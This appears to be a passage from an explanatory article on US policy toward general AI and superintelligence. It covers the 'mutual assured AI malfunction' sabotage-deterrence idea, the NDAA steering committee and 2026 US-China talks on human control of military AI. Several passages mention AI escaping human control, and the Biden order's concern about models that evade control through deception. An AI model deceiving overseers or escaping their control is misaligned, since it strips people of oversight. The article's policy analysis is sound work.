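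A government that builds superintelligence first may be able to disarm or dominate everyone else if it controls the system. If it loses control, the system may threaten every country. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could spy on it, corrupt its software, cut off its electricity or, in the extreme, bomb its data centers. Each government should therefore expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, and hold back. The three men called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

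The more valuable superintelligence looks, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter a government from pursuing it. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and would lose 20 if its rivals wrecked the project. If *s* is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, the government's expected gain from trying is 100(1 − *s*) − 20*s*, which is negative only when *s* is above about 83%. If the government values winning at 1,000, *s* has to be above 98%. Fear of losing control makes winning less attractive, so less reliable sabotage would be enough to deter the government.

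Rivals would also have to notice the project in time, which might be difficult if the decisive step is a better algorithm rather than a bigger data center. And they would have to risk retaliation, because bombing a data center on American soil is an attack on the United States, whatever the reason. Soon after publication, three RAND researchers warned that such threats could make relations between nuclear powers less stable. Schmidt and his coauthors accepted that sabotage was dangerous, and proposed that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build data centers away from cities and allow some inspection.

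The strategy differs most from the commission's report in how it treats American success. In 2021 the members assumed that the country would be safer the further ahead it got, but by 2025 Schmidt thought that an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence could itself cause a war or a disaster. He and his coauthors also named loss of control as a central danger, which the commission had not.

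Much of the old program survives, however, in the strategy's two other parts, which cover keeping AI from terrorists and competing with China. They call for domestic chipmaking, tighter control over where advanced chips go, better protection of AI models from theft, and more military use of AI. The strategy also rejects a voluntary halt to AI development, because nobody could be sure that other countries had stopped. Schmidt now opposed a bid for monopoly, but he still wanted the United States to compete.

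### Matheny and Horvitz

Jason Matheny worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House before becoming president of RAND in July 2022. He was a trustee of the AI company Anthropic until December 2023. In an August 2023 article for The Washington Post, he proposed government oversight of the most powerful models at the hardware, training and deployment stages. He did not favor a general halt. When senators asked him in April 2023 about a pause in AI development, he said an international one would be nearly impossible to verify.

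Politico reported that RAND had helped with parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. It listed models that evade human control through deception among the dangers that justified these requirements. The requirements put into practice a form of the monitoring that the commission had recommended in 2021. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

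In March 2023, Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers published a paper on early tests of GPT-4, which they thought could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of general AI. The claim was controversial, and Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI, which made GPT-4. Horvitz had earlier doubted that people would lose control of AI, but in May 2023 he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

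The same month, he told Fortune that he would prefer faster AI research to a six-month pause. In June 2025 he criticized a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI, arguing that good rules and controls could help the field advance. That view agrees with the appendix he helped write for the commission. His main change was to sign a warning about extinction.

### General AI in official documents

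In March 2024 a small company called Gladstone AI published a report for the State Department that paid more attention to loss of control than the commission had. Its staff had talked to more than 200 people, and warned that advanced AI might in the worst case threaten human extinction. They recommended that Congress create an agency to license powerful models and ban training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The State Department paid for the work but did not endorse its conclusions, and Congress did not enact the limits.

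The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took the opposite approach that November, when it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating for resources and Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The members described general AI as a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Such a system would be hard to supervise, but none of the six technology recommendations that MeriTalk listed was about how to control it.

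The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had offered little proof that China was racing to build general AI. Schmidt and his coauthors argued that China would see an American project of that size and try to sabotage it. Participants at the September 2025 forum in the Capitol were also skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They thought China was concentrating on spreading AI through its existing industries. If so, the two countries were not simply racing to build general AI.

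Congress chose something much smaller, a steering committee in the Pentagon. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) in July 2025 to create it as the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The defense act for fiscal 2026 includes a version under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explained that the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and that its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

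The full text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws. The committee must:

- forecast which technologies could lead to general AI;
- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that approach or reach it;
- assess whether people could override such systems;
- study any attempt by America's adversaries to build general AI, and plan defenses against its use.

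This gives named officials the job of watching for general AI, nearly five years after the commission recommended monitoring without naming anyone to do it. Override is also close to the problem of loss of control, although Congress presented it as a way for commanders to keep oversight of their missions. The act does not define general AI. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), an earlier version described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. Without that definition, the Pentagon's leaders have more freedom to decide what to watch for.

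The committee may not achieve much. As Basumallik and colleagues pointed out, Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, there was no public sign that it existed. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a briefing in March, and the subjects he suggested concerned AI competition with China.

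The act's other AI provisions show that concern about safety can easily coexist with rivalry. Kraus noted that Congress also banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and restricted American investment in Chinese AI. The Pentagon's leaders put much more weight on speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The commission had also considered delay the greater risk in 2021, but it wanted advanced AI to stay aligned with human values and had not proposed accepting poor alignment in order to move faster.

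### Talks on "super intelligence"

President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and planned for it to meet by November. The name is misleading, because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term. But ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one uses only "AI Dialogue". Under both statements, the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for warning each other about incidents.

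On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The commission had not listed testing advanced civilian models among its subjects for talks with China.

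Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is broader than the commission's proposal, which covered only nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, which makes it less firm than a public declaration. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under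 human control.

The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described the quarrel over chips as unresolved. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), although he also said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules.

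Three days after the meeting, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. VOA quoted him as saying he found it hard to imagine how people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

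Taking general AI seriously has therefore not ended the race framing, and in some cases has strengthened it. A government that thinks it can control general AI has more reason to race as the technology gets closer, because winning looks more valuable. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reasoned this way in 2024. The case for racing weakens when people doubt that the winner could control what it built, as Gladstone AI's staff did, and as Schmidt partly did in 2025. Officials in Washington have mostly tried to hold both views, competing for the lead while discussing a few shared dangers.

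Bessent defended this combination by saying that keeping a person involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for a decision to start an attack, which both countries have reason to leave to people. It is less plausible for testing models before release, because thorough tests take time, and a government that believes the winner takes everything will be reluctant to take that time.
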